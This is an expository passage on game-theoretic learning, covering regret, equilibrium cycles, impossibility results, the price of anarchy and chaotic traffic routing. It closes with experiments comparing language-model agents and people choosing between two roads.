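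The distribution of play over this cycle is a correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks one of the six steps at random and tells each player only their own move. If the row player is told to play paper, the column player is equally likely to have been told rock or scissors. Against that mixture, paper earns 0 on average, rock earns (−6 + 1)/2 = −2.5, and scissors earns (−1 − 6)/2 = −3.5, so the row player does best by following the recommendation. The same reasoning applies to the other recommendations.

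The players therefore have zero swap regret, but they are still easy to beat. The column player cycles through scissors, paper, paper, rock, rock, scissors. A row player who noticed the pattern could win every round. Swap regret doesn't measure this possible gain because it only covers replacing an action in the same way every time, and here the right replacement for rock differs between steps 1 and 2.

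Hartline also gives a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. Half the time the row player plays scissors and the column player plays paper, and half the time they swap. Each earns 0 on average. Committing beforehand to rock would also earn 0, while paper would earn −3.5 and scissors −2.5, so neither player gains by committing. But a player told to play paper knows that the other will play scissors, and would win by playing rock instead. Always switching from paper to rock in this way would raise that player's average payoff by 1 per round.

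The Nash equilibrium, which pays each player −2 per round, is the worst long-run result for two no-regret learners in this game. Whatever the opponent does in a round, the learner's three actions would pay 1, −1 and −6 in some order, or −2 on average. The best single action over many rounds therefore earns at least −2 per round, and a no-regret learner eventually does about as well as that action. The players' combined payoff is at most 0, which they reach whenever they avoid ties.

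### Shapley's game and fictitious play

In fictitious play, which dates from around 1950, each player best-responds to the frequencies of the opponent's past actions. This is the follow-the-leader algorithm with an opponent that is also learning. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley constructed a game with three actions per player in which fictitious play never settles. Until then, many researchers had believed that learning justified the Nash equilibrium, according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026). Shapley's game has a single equilibrium, but play near it spirals away and ends up cycling through six combinations of actions.

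The costly-ties game has the same kind of cycle. If the row player starts with rock and the column player with scissors, and indifferent players keep their current actions, fictitious play goes through the six combinations in the order above, staying longer at each one.

| Row, column | Rounds spent there | Row player's average payoff so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rock, scissors | 1 | 1.00 |
| Rock, paper | 4 | −0.60 |
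| Scissors, paper | 18 | 0.65 |
| Scissors, rock | 75 | −0.61 |
| Paper, rock | 314 | 0.62 |
| Paper, scissors | 1,306 | −0.61 |

As the history grows, it takes more new evidence to change a player's best response. Each stay is roughly four times as long as the one before and makes up about three quarters of all play so far, so the frequencies never settle. After these 1,718 rounds, neither player's regret is above 0.003 per round. Welfare has been 0 in every round, but the row player's average payoff has swung between about +0.6 and −0.6, so the result of evaluating that player alone would depend mostly on when the evaluation took place.

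Matching pennies behaves differently because its cycle has only four combinations. According to Biggar and Papadimitriou, when fictitious play follows a stable cycle of four combinations, its time average converges to a Nash equilibrium. They cite a proof by Krishna and Sjöström that in two-player games with a fully mixed equilibrium, the time average of continuous-time fictitious play does not converge if the cycle is longer than four.

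Biggar and Papadimitriou also prove a sufficient condition for a cycle to be stable. It uses a graph with an arrow from one combination of actions to another whenever a single player would gain by making that switch. A sink equilibrium is a set of combinations that can all reach each other along the arrows, with no arrow leading out of the set. If a sink equilibrium is a single cycle, it is stable under the continuous-time version of best response, and it attracts nearby play under the replicator dynamic, the continuous-time limit of multiplicative weights. In the costly-ties game, each combination without a tie has exactly one outgoing arrow, to the next step in the table, so the theorem applies.

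The penalty for ties also pushes play away from the Nash equilibrium. If one player leans towards rock, the other learns to avoid rock, which makes rock safer for the first. If both use multiplicative weights and see the expected payoffs, each round close to equilibrium multiplies the difference between the logarithms of their weights by about $1+2\eta$. At a step size of $\eta=0.1$, the difference doubles in about four rounds.

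Two copies of the same program that start with identical probabilities are an exception. Both update on the same expected payoffs, so their probabilities stay identical, and with a small step size they converge to the equilibrium, where each loses 2 a round. If they learned from the actual moves instead, chance would soon make their probabilities differ.

### Why no simple rule always reaches equilibrium

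Perhaps a cleverer rule would always reach a Nash equilibrium. Theorists have proved several results against this hope, under quite different assumptions.

One obstacle to reaching equilibrium is that players don't know each other's payoffs. A learning rule is *uncoupled* if a player's behaviour depends on its own payoffs and on what the others do, but not on the others' payoffs. Multiplicative weights, regret matching and fictitious play are all uncoupled. In 2003, Hart and Mas-Colell proved that in continuous time, no deterministic uncoupled rule of a broad class leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. They later proved a version for players who may randomise but remember only the previous round. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) goes through the short argument.

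Suppose a game with at least four players and two actions each has a pure equilibrium, and also a loop of action combinations at each of which exactly one player would gain by switching. Let Ann be that player at some point $v$ on the loop. Now suppose a second game differs only in Ann's payoffs, and $v$ is its only pure equilibrium. A rule that always reaches a pure equilibrium must keep everyone at $v$ in the second game. The other players can't tell the two games apart, so they must also stay at $v$ in the original. Only Ann can move, and with two actions she can only move to the next point on the loop, so play that starts on the loop never leaves it.

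This argument depends on both the short memory and the requirement that the equilibrium be exact. Hart and Mas-Colell also found a random uncoupled rule that reaches approximate equilibria.

Another obstacle is computation. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so a fast algorithm for it, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the game, would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the complexity class PPAD. Researchers generally believe that no such algorithm exists. If they are right, no learning rule with quickly computable steps can reach an equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds in every game, because simulating the players would be a fast way to find one. Correlated equilibria don't have this problem, since linear programming finds them quickly.

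The hardness result concerns how the time needed to reach an equilibrium grows as games get larger. It doesn't settle whether some learning rule eventually reaches one, and it is irrelevant to the costly-ties game, whose equilibrium is easy to work out by hand.

### A loop of equilibria

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved a more general impossibility theorem in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*. It holds even if players know everything about each other's payoffs and have unlimited computing power. It assumes only that the next mixed strategies depend on the current ones alone, without randomness, and that small changes in the current strategies cause small changes in the next. The proof uses a game by Kohlberg and Mertens.

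| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six cells are pure equilibria: (A, A), (A, C), (B, C), (B, B), (C, B) and (C, A). Each differs from the next, and the last from the first, in one player's action. All mixtures between neighbours are also equilibria, so the game's equilibria form a closed loop.

However, the set of all pairs of mixed strategies is a solid without holes. If play from every starting point flowed steadily into the loop, the flow would continuously deform this solid into a ring. That is impossible for the same reason that a rubber disc can't shrink onto its rim without tearing. Play from some starting points must therefore stay away from the equilibria. Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, which describes the holes in a set that attracts or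 repels play.

The difficulty remains with approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the strategies from which no player can gain more than 0.09 by switching still form a ring. The hole in the ring closes at a tolerance somewhere between 0.09 and 0.12. For a smaller tolerance, the result also holds for all games with payoffs close enough to this game's.

The theorem depends on a strict definition of convergence. A point is *chain recurrent* if the dynamic would bring it back to itself with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. The theorem shows that the set of these points can't be exactly the game's set of Nash equilibria. Under a weaker definition, having everyone move straight towards one chosen equilibrium is a trivial solution.

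That solution is useless as a model of learning, because the players would have to know the equilibrium before they started. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) formalizes this objection. The Kohlberg–Mertens game is degenerate, meaning that some mixed strategy has more pure best responses than actions it uses. Almost all games are non-degenerate, and for those, convergent dynamics exist even under the strict definition. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjecture that the obstacle is the computation needed for a single step. If some dynamic with quickly computable steps led to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point in every game, then P would equal PPAD.

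The conjecture doesn't follow from the ordinary hardness result, because such a dynamic might take exponentially many steps. The paper proves special cases:

- If the dynamic always heads straight for one equilibrium, a single query gives a line that contains it. The paper shows how to find an equilibrium on a given line quickly, so quickly computable steps would make P equal to PPAD.
- A second family divides the strategy space into regions with one target equilibrium each. A random point's direction then leads exactly to an equilibrium only if the game has just one. Deciding whether it has just one is NP-hard, so quick steps would have consequences that most researchers consider very unlikely.
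- If a dynamic comes with a quickly computable measure of progress that changes in the same direction at every step until equilibrium, then PPAD would equal a class called CLS, which researchers broadly believe to be different.

The general conjecture remains unproved, and the paper explains why the usual method probably won't work. Such a proof would use an algorithm that queries an unknown dynamic at polynomially many points and finds an equilibrium from the answers. If P and PPAD differ, an adversary can answer each query with a tiny step that the algorithm could have calculated itself, and afterwards describe a convergent dynamic that fits all the answers.

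### Games in which simple rules do settle

In some games, even very simple rules reach an equilibrium. A potential game has a single function of everyone's actions, called the potential, that rises whenever a player gains by switching. Chicken is a potential game, with a potential of 0 if both drivers stop, 1 if exactly one goes, and −4 if both go. When a driver switches, their payoff changes by the same amount as the potential. If players switch one at a time, and only when they gain, the potential keeps rising. There are finitely many combinations of actions, so play must stop at a pure Nash equilibrium. The costly-ties game can't have a potential, because its players can make six switches in a row, each a gain for the player who switches, and end up where they started.

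Potential games are rare among games with random payoffs, but Johnston and colleagues show that players can usually reach a pure equilibrium in games with much less structure. They study games that have a pure equilibrium and in which players are never indifferent between two of their own actions. If the number of players $n$ is large enough relative to the number of actions, at least a fraction $1-e^{-cn}$ of these games are *connected*, for some constant $c>0$. In a connected game, best responses by one player at a time can lead from any combination of actions that is not an equilibrium to every pure equilibrium. At most a fraction $e^{-c'n2^n}$ of the games have no best-response cycles, for another constant $c'>0$, and these include every potential game.

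A simple uncoupled rule is then enough to reach equilibrium. In each round, each player independently plays a best response to the previous round's actions with some fixed probability, and otherwise repeats its own last action. The players always have some chance of moving one at a time along a path to an equilibrium, so they eventually reach one and stay there. The loops behind Hart and Mas-Colell's proof still exist, but they are exponentially rare.

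This is good news for learning, but it leaves large gaps. Johnston and colleagues don't bound how long the process takes, and the connected share stays strictly below one when the number of players is fixed and the number of actions grows. They also cite a result by Rinott and Scarsini implying that about 37% of large random games have no pure equilibrium. And the games that people and firms play aren't a random sample. Players settle easily in a prisoner's dilemma, but they settle on mutual defection.

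### When cycling beats every equilibrium

*Beyond the Nash Equilibrium Barrier* (Kleinberg, Ligett and colleagues, 2011) studies a game in which learners do far better than they would at its only equilibrium. Three players sit in a circle, and each chooses heads or tails. A player's payoff depends only on its own choice and that of the player before it. It earns 0 for matching that player, 1 for playing heads against tails, and $M \ge 1$ for playing tails against heads.

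In equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability $1/(M+1)$, which makes the next player indifferent between heads and tails. Total welfare is $3M/(M+1)$, which is below 3 however large $M$ is. The best possible total is $M+1$, which the players get whenever two of them match and the third differs. If $M=9$, the equilibrium total is 2.7 and the best is 10. The equilibrium total is low because each player chooses tails 90% of the time, so all three match and earn nothing in 73% of rounds.

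Under the replicator dynamic, the three players approach a cycle through the six combinations in which exactly two match, so welfare approaches $M+1$. The proof requires $M\ge 7$ and starting probabilities that are not all equal. It first shows that welfare rises whenever it is at or below the equilibrium level, except at the equilibrium. Above that level, another quantity falls to zero, which drives play towards the boundary, where at least one player's choice is nearly certain. The last step shows that the players keep cycling through the six combinations.

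In this cycle, one learner is always earning 0, another 1 and the third $M$. The theorem is about the total and doesn't guarantee that the three take equal turns. Its assumptions also exclude identical starting points, from which the three learners would stay identical, as the two copies did in the costly-ties game.

*Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) gives a weaker guarantee for a wider class of games, in which each player has two actions and the players affect one another in a circle. Under mild conditions on the payoffs, average welfare under follow-the-regularized-leader dynamics is at least as high as at the worst Nash equilibrium. As in the costly-ties game, this is because there is an equilibrium that gives each player only what it could guarantee itself against any opponents, and no-regret learners eventually earn at least that much.

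### Describing a game by where play ends up

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras propose replacing the Nash equilibrium as the standard description of a game. Their description takes a probability distribution over the players' initial strategies and gives the probability that the replicator dynamic ends up at each attractor. An attractor is a set of strategies that draws in all play starting close enough to it.

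In the costly-ties game, the attractor predicts long-run welfare much better than the Nash equilibrium does. The attractor is the six-step cycle, in which the players never tie, so it gives the correct welfare of 0 for play that ends up there, while the equilibrium gives −4. In the three-player game with $M=9$, the corresponding totals are 10 and 2.7. The result does not depend on one particular learning rule. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under the replicator dynamic exactly when it is stable under continuous-time best response, and they give a polynomial-time test for both.

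Matching pennies is a harder test. Play under the replicator dynamic circles without moving inwards or outwards, so no smaller region attracts it and the only attractor is the entire strategy space. This result is correct but almost uninformative, and it doesn't distinguish ordinary from optimistic multiplicative weights.

An attractor also doesn't specify how long play stays at each point. In the costly-ties game, this timing doesn't affect welfare, which is 0 everywhere on the cycle, but it does affect what each player earns. If welfare varied around a cycle, we would need the timing to calculate the players' total earnings too. Some attractors are much more complicated than cycles. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) show in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* that learners can be chaotic even when their swap regret shrinks at the fastest possible rate.

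It is also unclear whether anyone can compute the description. Biggar and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a polynomial-time algorithm can list a game's attractors. Milionis and colleagues used chain recurrence for their impossibility theorem, but they think it is the wrong tool for describing games in general, because a small change in the dynamic can change the set of recurrent points. They recommend a coarser description that such changes do not alter.

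Learning doesn't always lead to a better outcome than equilibrium. Kleinberg and colleagues describe earlier work by Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, who measured the welfare loss at sink equilibria instead of Nash equilibria. In some games that loss is very large even though the price of anarchy is 1.

Piliouras and colleagues emphasise a further problem with comparing welfare by ratios. Adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs changes the ratio but not the player's behaviour, since learning rules such as multiplicative weights respond only to differences between the payoffs of actions. If we add 3 to every payoff in the costly-ties game, the best total is 6 and the equilibrium total is 2, so the price of anarchy is 3. If we add 7 instead, the totals are 14 and 10 and the price of anarchy is 1.4, even though the players' probabilities are the same in every round.

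## Two roads to work, where average traffic looks right and total cost is high

In the last two games, play that never settled either left the players no worse off overall or helped them. For commuters, it can mean longer travel times. Choosing a route is a congestion game because the travel time on each road depends only on how many drivers use it. Congestion games are potential games, so drivers who switch one at a time, and only to save time, always end up at an equilibrium. If they all switch at once, traffic may never settle. Even when it does, selfish route choice can waste time.

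### What equilibrium itself costs

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest case. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow one takes $x$ hours when a share $x$ of the drivers use it. The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so everyone uses it and every trip takes an hour. If half the drivers used the wide road instead, they would still need an hour, but the other half would need only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

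In an example from the mathematician Dietrich Braess, an extra road makes everybody worse off. Each of two routes has one narrow stretch, which costs $x$, the share of drivers using it, and one wide stretch, which always costs 1. Drivers split evenly, so each trip costs 1.5. The city then builds a free link that lets drivers use both narrow stretches and skip the wide ones. That trip costs only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at first, so drivers switch to it. Once everyone has switched, both narrow stretches cost 1 and each trip costs 2. Nobody gains by going back, because the old routes now also cost 2. *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025) uses this network to test learning agents. According to *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (2026), researchers have observed the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

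Both examples have a ratio of 4/3. Roughgarden and Tardos proved that no network has a higher ratio if costs are linear (a constant plus a multiple of the traffic) and each driver is a negligible share of the traffic. Steeper costs can raise the ratio, which would be about 3.5 if Pigou's narrow road took $x^{10}$ hours. Even then, as Tardos states in *Learning outcome in repeated games*, traffic at equilibrium never costs more than the best possible routing of twice as many drivers.

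Estimates for real cities are less exact. *How bad is selfish routing in practice?* (2017) compared the journey times of Singapore students who went to school by private transport with the best times from Google's directions service. The students' trips took 1.40 times as long as the best trips in heavy traffic and 1.94 times as long as the best trips in light traffic. The paper uses these figures as bounds on the true ratio. By contrast, *Data-Driven Models of Selfish Routing* (2020) cites traffic measurements that put real networks close to the optimum, and argues that Pigou's network is not a realistic model of traffic. It points out that a ratio of 2 would mean the average commuter could travel twice as fast.

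The loss also changes with demand. In a standard model of the roads of Sioux Falls, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) found that the price of anarchy is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour, is higher at intermediate demand, and falls steadily back towards 1 in very heavy traffic. Earlier studies of London, New York and Boston reached similar conclusions. Some networks are exceptions, including one with three roads where the ratio stays above 1 at every level of demand. But for many networks, equilibrium analysis suggests that selfish routing is no cause for concern in very heavy traffic.

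### Why low regret limits the total cost

These results assume that drivers have reached an equilibrium. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) showed that many such bounds also hold when drivers only have low regret, even if their route choices never settle.

Let $s$ be everyone's current routes and $C(s)$ their total cost. Let $s^*$ be the routes that minimise the total, with $s_i^*$ as driver $i$'s route among them, and let $H_i(s)$ be the cost driver $i$ would have after changing to $s_i^*$ while everyone else kept their current route. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth, for some $\mu<1$, if for every $s$

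$$\sum_i H_i(s)\ \le\ \lambda\,C(s^*)+\mu\,C(s).$$

In a smooth game, then, if the current total is far above the optimum, at least one driver would save time by changing to the optimal route. Now suppose the drivers play for many rounds, and driver $i$ has regret $R_i$ per round. Always taking $s_i^*$ is one of the fixed choices that regret covers, so driver $i$'s average cost is at most $R_i$ more than that choice would have cost. Adding up over all drivers and using smoothness in every round, the average total cost $\bar C$ satisfies

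$$\bar C\ \le\ \lambda\,C(s^*)+\mu\,\bar C+\sum_i R_i,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar C\ \le\ \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*)+\frac{1}{1-\mu}\sum_i R_i .$$

The drivers don't need to know the optimal routes. They only need to have no regret about not taking them.

For linear costs and a finite number of drivers, the constants are $\lambda=5/3$ and $\mu=1/3$. If $z$ drivers use a road now and $y$ use it in the optimum, a driver who moves there meets at most $z+1$ cars, counting their own. The proof then needs only the inequality

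$$y(z+1)\le\tfrac53y^2+\tfrac13z^2,$$

which holds for all whole numbers from 0 upwards. The resulting bound is $\frac{5/3}{2/3}=\frac52$.

Three drivers are enough for an equilibrium to cost 2.5 times the optimum. Suppose there are six roads, $A_1,A_2,A_3,B_1,B_2,B_3$, and the cost of using each road equals the number of drivers on it. Driver 1 can use either $A_1$ and $B_1$, or $A_2$, $A_3$ and $B_2$. The other two drivers have the same options with the road numbers rotated. If all three take their short routes, each has a cost of 2. If all three take their long routes, every $A$ road carries two drivers and every $B$ road carries one, so each driver's cost is 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. A driver who then switches alone to the short route still has a cost of 3 + 2 = 5. The long routes are therefore an equilibrium with a total cost of 15, while the optimum is 6.

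If each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, the "+1" disappears and the inequality becomes $yz\le y^2+\frac14z^2$, which gives the 4/3 bound again.

The bound is useful only if regret is small compared with the travel cost. It approaches the plain ratio as regret shrinks to zero, but stays higher if regret remains a fixed share of the travel cost. The bound also requires each round to be a fresh copy of the same game. Tardos notes that this is reasonable for the morning rush hour, but not for internet packets, because routers must resend dropped packets later. In one such queueing model, Gaitonde and Tardos found that no-regret routing needs twice as much server capacity as central scheduling to keep the queues under control.

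Smoothness limits total cost but doesn't guarantee that play converges to equilibrium. In *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria*, Anagnostides and Sandholm (2025) point out that two-player zero-sum games are smooth with no loss of welfare, yet ordinary learning rules can fail to approach equilibrium in them, as in matching pennies. They prove that optimistic rules do approach an approximate equilibrium in large games where smoothness guarantees nearly full efficiency.

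### Two identical roads

Now take two identical roads, each with a cost equal to its load. Total demand is $N$, and a share $x$ of the drivers use road one, so the roads cost $Nx$ and $N(1-x)$. The total cost is

$$N^2\bigl[x^2+(1-x)^2\bigr]=\tfrac12N^2+2N^2\bigl(x-\tfrac12\bigr)^2 .$$

The even split is both the only equilibrium and the best outcome, so the price of anarchy is 1.

Suppose that every driver uses multiplicative weights with step size $\eta$ and learns each evening what both roads cost that day. There are so many drivers that the share on road one equals each driver's probability of choosing it. In log-odds, $a=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, one day changes traffic to

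$$a'=a-\eta N(2x-1)\ \approx\ \Bigl(1-\frac{\eta N}{2}\Bigr)a\quad\text{near the even split.}$$

When $\eta N=1$, the imbalance halves every day. When $\eta N=2$, it almost vanishes in one day. When $\eta N=3$, drivers overcorrect, so the busier road changes daily, but the imbalance still halves. Once $\eta N$ exceeds 4, drivers overcorrect so much that small imbalances grow, which makes the even split unstable.

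At $\eta N=5.5$, if 51% of drivers start on road one, the percentages on the following days are 48, 53, 45, 59, 35, 74, 17, 89, 10 and 90. Traffic then keeps flipping between about 90/10 and 10/90. The swings stop growing there because the two roads' costs differ by $0.8N$, which divides the odds of choosing the busier road by $e^{0.8\times5.5}\approx81$, just enough to turn odds of 9 to 1 into 1 to 9.

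| Traffic flips between | $\eta N$ | Average load on each road | Average total cost | Excess over optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no flipping | below 4 | $0.5N$ | $0.50N^2$ | 0% |
| 60/40 and 40/60 | 4.05 | $0.5N$ | $0.52N^2$ | 4% |
| 75/25 and 25/75 | 4.39 | $0.5N$ | $0.625N^2$ | 25% |
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 5.49 | $0.5N$ | $0.82N^2$ | 64% |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 9.38 | $0.5N$ | $0.98N^2$ | 96% |

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2020), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed this model. They proved that above the threshold, the two-day flip attracts every starting point except a countable set, and that as demand grows the flip approaches the worst possible outcome, with everyone on the same road every day. (Their threshold is 8 instead of 4 because their roads cost half their load.)

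Equilibrium analysis predicts that adding drivers makes traffic more efficient. With $N$ drivers on two identical roads, the worst equilibrium has everyone choosing at random, at an expected cost of $(N+1)/2$ each, while the optimum costs $N/2$. The ratio is $1+1/N$, which approaches 1 as $N$ grows. But with a fixed step size, adding drivers also pushes $\eta N$ past 4, so learning goes wrong under the same conditions in which equilibrium analysis predicts the least inefficiency.

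### Unequal roads and chaos

If the roads differ, traffic can become chaotic instead of just flipping between two states. Suppose one road costs 0.6 times its load and the other 1.4 times. At equilibrium 70% of drivers take the better road, which is again the best possible split. When the two multipliers add up to 2, as they do here and for the identical roads, an equilibrium with shares $b$ and $1-b$ becomes unstable once $\eta N$ exceeds $1/(b(1-b))$. This threshold is 4 for identical roads and about 4.8 for a 70/30 split. In Chotibut and colleagues' simulations of this case, as demand rises further, traffic repeats every two days, then every four, and eventually becomes chaotic.

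Chaos is provably inevitable for any two unequal roads if demand is high enough. Let $b$ be the equilibrium share of the less popular road, so $b$ is below one half. This road's share falls over three days exactly when its three daily shares add up to more than $3b$. Suppose $b=0.3$ and the road starts with 20% of traffic. If demand is high, nearly everyone takes the road the next day because its cost was low. The first two shares already add up to about 1.2, which is more than 0.9, so after three days the road has less than 20% of traffic. Its share has therefore gone up after one day and down after three, and by a theorem on one-dimensional dynamics, this pattern implies a cycle of exactly three days. By a theorem of Sharkovsky, cycles of every other length then exist too, and by a theorem of Li and Yorke, the system is chaotic. Chaos here means that there are uncountably many starting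 points such that traffic from any two of them repeatedly comes arbitrarily close together but also keeps moving apart.

Among sets of parallel roads with linear costs, only two identical roads do not become chaotic at high enough demand. Even three identical roads do. If two of the three start with equal traffic, they stay equal and together behave like a single road with an equilibrium share of 2/3, so the system reduces to the case of two unequal roads. Chotibut and colleagues also extended the results to polynomial costs, finite numbers of drivers, and drivers who differ from one another.

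Throughout the chaos, the average share on each road still converges exactly to its equilibrium value. The average total cost, compared with the optimum, is

$$1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{b(1-b)},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the daily share. For the 90/10 flip this is 1 + 0.16/0.25 = 1.64. A share between 0 and 1 with mean $b$ can't have a variance above $b(1-b)$, so on two roads with these costs the instability can at most double the total cost. The cost can also depend on where traffic started. With an equilibrium share of 0.61, some levels of demand allow two different stable cycles with different variances.

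*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extended the analysis to many other follow-the-regularized-leader rules. The choice of penalty changes the threshold but doesn't remove it. With a log-barrier penalty, for example, the even split on two identical roads stays stable up to $\eta N=8$. In every case, traffic on unequal roads becomes chaotic at high enough demand, while average traffic still converges to equilibrium.

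They also found that one specially constructed penalty produces behaviour that doesn't occur with multiplicative weights. The equilibrium is stable, so traffic that starts close to it returns to it, but traffic from some other starting points stays chaotic forever. An engineer who tested such a system with only small disturbances would wrongly conclude that it was safe.

### What the averages hide and regret reveals

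Suppose a city counts cars on the two identical roads during the 90/10 flip and publishes monthly averages. On average, each road carries half the traffic and has a travel cost of $0.5N$. Both figures equal their equilibrium values. But the average *driver's* travel cost is $0.82N$, because 90% of drivers are on the crowded road every day. Averaging a road's cost over days gives quiet days as much weight as busy ones, even though far fewer drivers use the road on quiet days.

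The same problem affects estimates of the price of anarchy that assume drivers are at equilibrium. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016) uses traffic data from Eastern Massachusetts to infer where people travel and what they prefer, then compares selfish with optimal routing in the fitted model. This comparison measures the loss from selfish routing but not any loss from day-to-day swings.

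But the drivers' regret is large. A driver who had stayed on either road would have had a cost of $0.9N$ on half the days and $0.1N$ on the other half, or $0.5N$ on average. Regret is therefore $0.32N$ a day, which is 39% of the driver's actual average cost. Swap regret is larger, at $0.64N$, since taking the other road each day would have reduced the average cost to $0.18N$.

In this model, the drivers' total regret equals the social loss. Average traffic is at its equilibrium level, so a driver who used the same road every day would have had the equilibrium cost, which is also the optimal cost. Each driver's regret is their cost above that level. Summed over all drivers, regret is $0.32N^2$, the difference between the actual total cost of $0.82N^2$ and the optimum of $0.5N^2$. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, players had no regret but lost half of the available welfare.

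### How strongly do drivers react?

One could object that no sensible learning rule uses steps this large. The usual guarantee for multiplicative weights assumes costs between 0 and 1. Rescaling the costs to that range makes the step size $\eta N$. When $\eta N = 5.5$, one day of the worst possible congestion reduces a road's weight by 99.6%. If drivers keep $\eta$ below $4/N$, traffic converges to the even split.

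Any drivers whose regret really does vanish must also end up near the even split. On two identical roads, whatever rules the drivers use, their average regret per day is at least

$$2N\times\text{the average of }\bigl(x-\tfrac12\bigr)^2 .$$

If regret is 1% of the equilibrium cost, traffic is typically within about five percentage points of an even split. *Routing Without Regret* (Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett, 2010) proves a similar result for general networks in which each driver adds a negligible amount of traffic. As regret shrinks, nearly all drivers take routes that cost close to the least available on nearly all days. How quickly this happens depends on how steeply costs rise with traffic, and the paper proves that this dependence is unavoidable.

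Chotibut and colleagues don't dispute this, but they argue that real people react strongly. Behavioural economists have fitted experience-weighted attraction, a learning model that includes multiplicative weights as a special case, to choices in laboratory games. They often find a sensitivity to payoffs above 1, and one fit that closely resembles multiplicative weights has a sensitivity of 14.8. Doubling the traffic also doubles the delays, and we would expect drivers to react more to longer delays.

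The supplement to *The route to chaos in routing games* argues that rescaling costs makes little sense as a description of commuters. A New Yorker delayed by 20 minutes would have to divide the delay by the time the trip would take if every driver in the city chose the same street. Nobody knows that number, and anyone who used it would barely react to traffic. The usual regret guarantee can also take far too long to become useful. With ten parallel roads, a step size of 0.01 and costs that rise with the fourth power of traffic, the fixed part of the regret bound equals about 2.3 million days of equilibrium travel, or 6,300 years. Shrinking the step size over time does not always help either. If it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ after $n$ days, demand that grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$ can keep traffic chaotic forever.

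This is a good argument against assuming small steps, but a weaker argument that commuters take large ones. A sensitivity of 14.8 depends on the units of the laboratory payoffs, so it can't be applied directly to minutes on a road. The model also assumes that every driver reconsiders every day. If a random half did so each day, the even split would stay stable up to about $\eta N=8$.

### Experiments with automated drivers, language models and people

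Vehicles that choose their own routes might fit the model better than people do, since many of them could run the same software. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated such vehicles sharing roads with human drivers. Even in trivial cases, standard learning algorithms often failed to reach an optimal solution or needed long training, and human drivers could end up with longer trips. Simulation isn't enough to train the vehicles because there are no accurate models of how people choose routes, and training on real streets could destabilise traffic as human drivers adapt to the vehicles. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025) responds to the same failure by redesigning the reward that the vehicles learn to optimise.

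*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) is the closest experimental match to the two-road model. A trip in its game takes 20 minutes plus 80 minutes times the share of drivers on the same road, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. In the main experiment, 50 agents running the same small model, GPT-5.4 mini, each chose a road in each of 60 rounds. Each round, they saw their own last five trips, and in some runs they also received a daily message.

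| Daily message | What the agents did | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nearly all changed road every day | 96 minutes |
| Yesterday's time on both roads | Smaller swings | 71 minutes |
| Which road was less crowded | Stayed close to an even split | 64 minutes |
| The same, plus a warning that others might switch to it | About 96% used the same road | 95 minutes |

Without a message, the agents flipped between the roads as in the theory. In one run, the 50 agents started with a random split of 21 to 29. The split became 29 to 21, then 2 to 48, and the crowd then moved back and forth. If the two roads had equal average traffic over the run, as this pattern suggests, an agent that never changed road would have averaged about 60 minutes.

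The warning produced a different failure, which average traffic would reveal. The agents expected others to move to the quieter road, so they stayed on the busy one, and the runs were still stuck after 100 rounds. With 47 agents on the busy road and 3 on the quieter one, an agent that switched alone would have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also avoided the recommended road more when warned, but none of their runs got stuck. Turning on reasoning cut GPT-5.4 mini's average trip under the warning to between 70 and 75 minutes. But GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, got stuck at its default reasoning setting even without the warning.

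People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues put 240 participants into 12 groups of 20 and gave half of them yesterday's times and the other half the warning. Trips averaged 62 minutes in both conditions, about the same as if everyone had flipped a coin. No human group played without a message, so we don't know whether people would have flipped in that condition. Simulated learners who received yesterday's times swung heavily from one road to the other, so a population of identical learners was a poor model of these people. One plausible reason is that people differed from one another. Some consistently took the road that had been quieter the day before and others consistently avoided it, whereas the agents' tendencies were nearly identical.

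The researchers also mixed people and agents in groups of 20, all with the warning. When 15 of the 20 were agents, the average trip took 71 minutes, compared with about 96 in groups made up only of agents. But the agents averaged 80 minutes, while the five people, who had learned to take the road the agents avoided, averaged 44.

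## A low-regret learner facing an opponent who plans ahead

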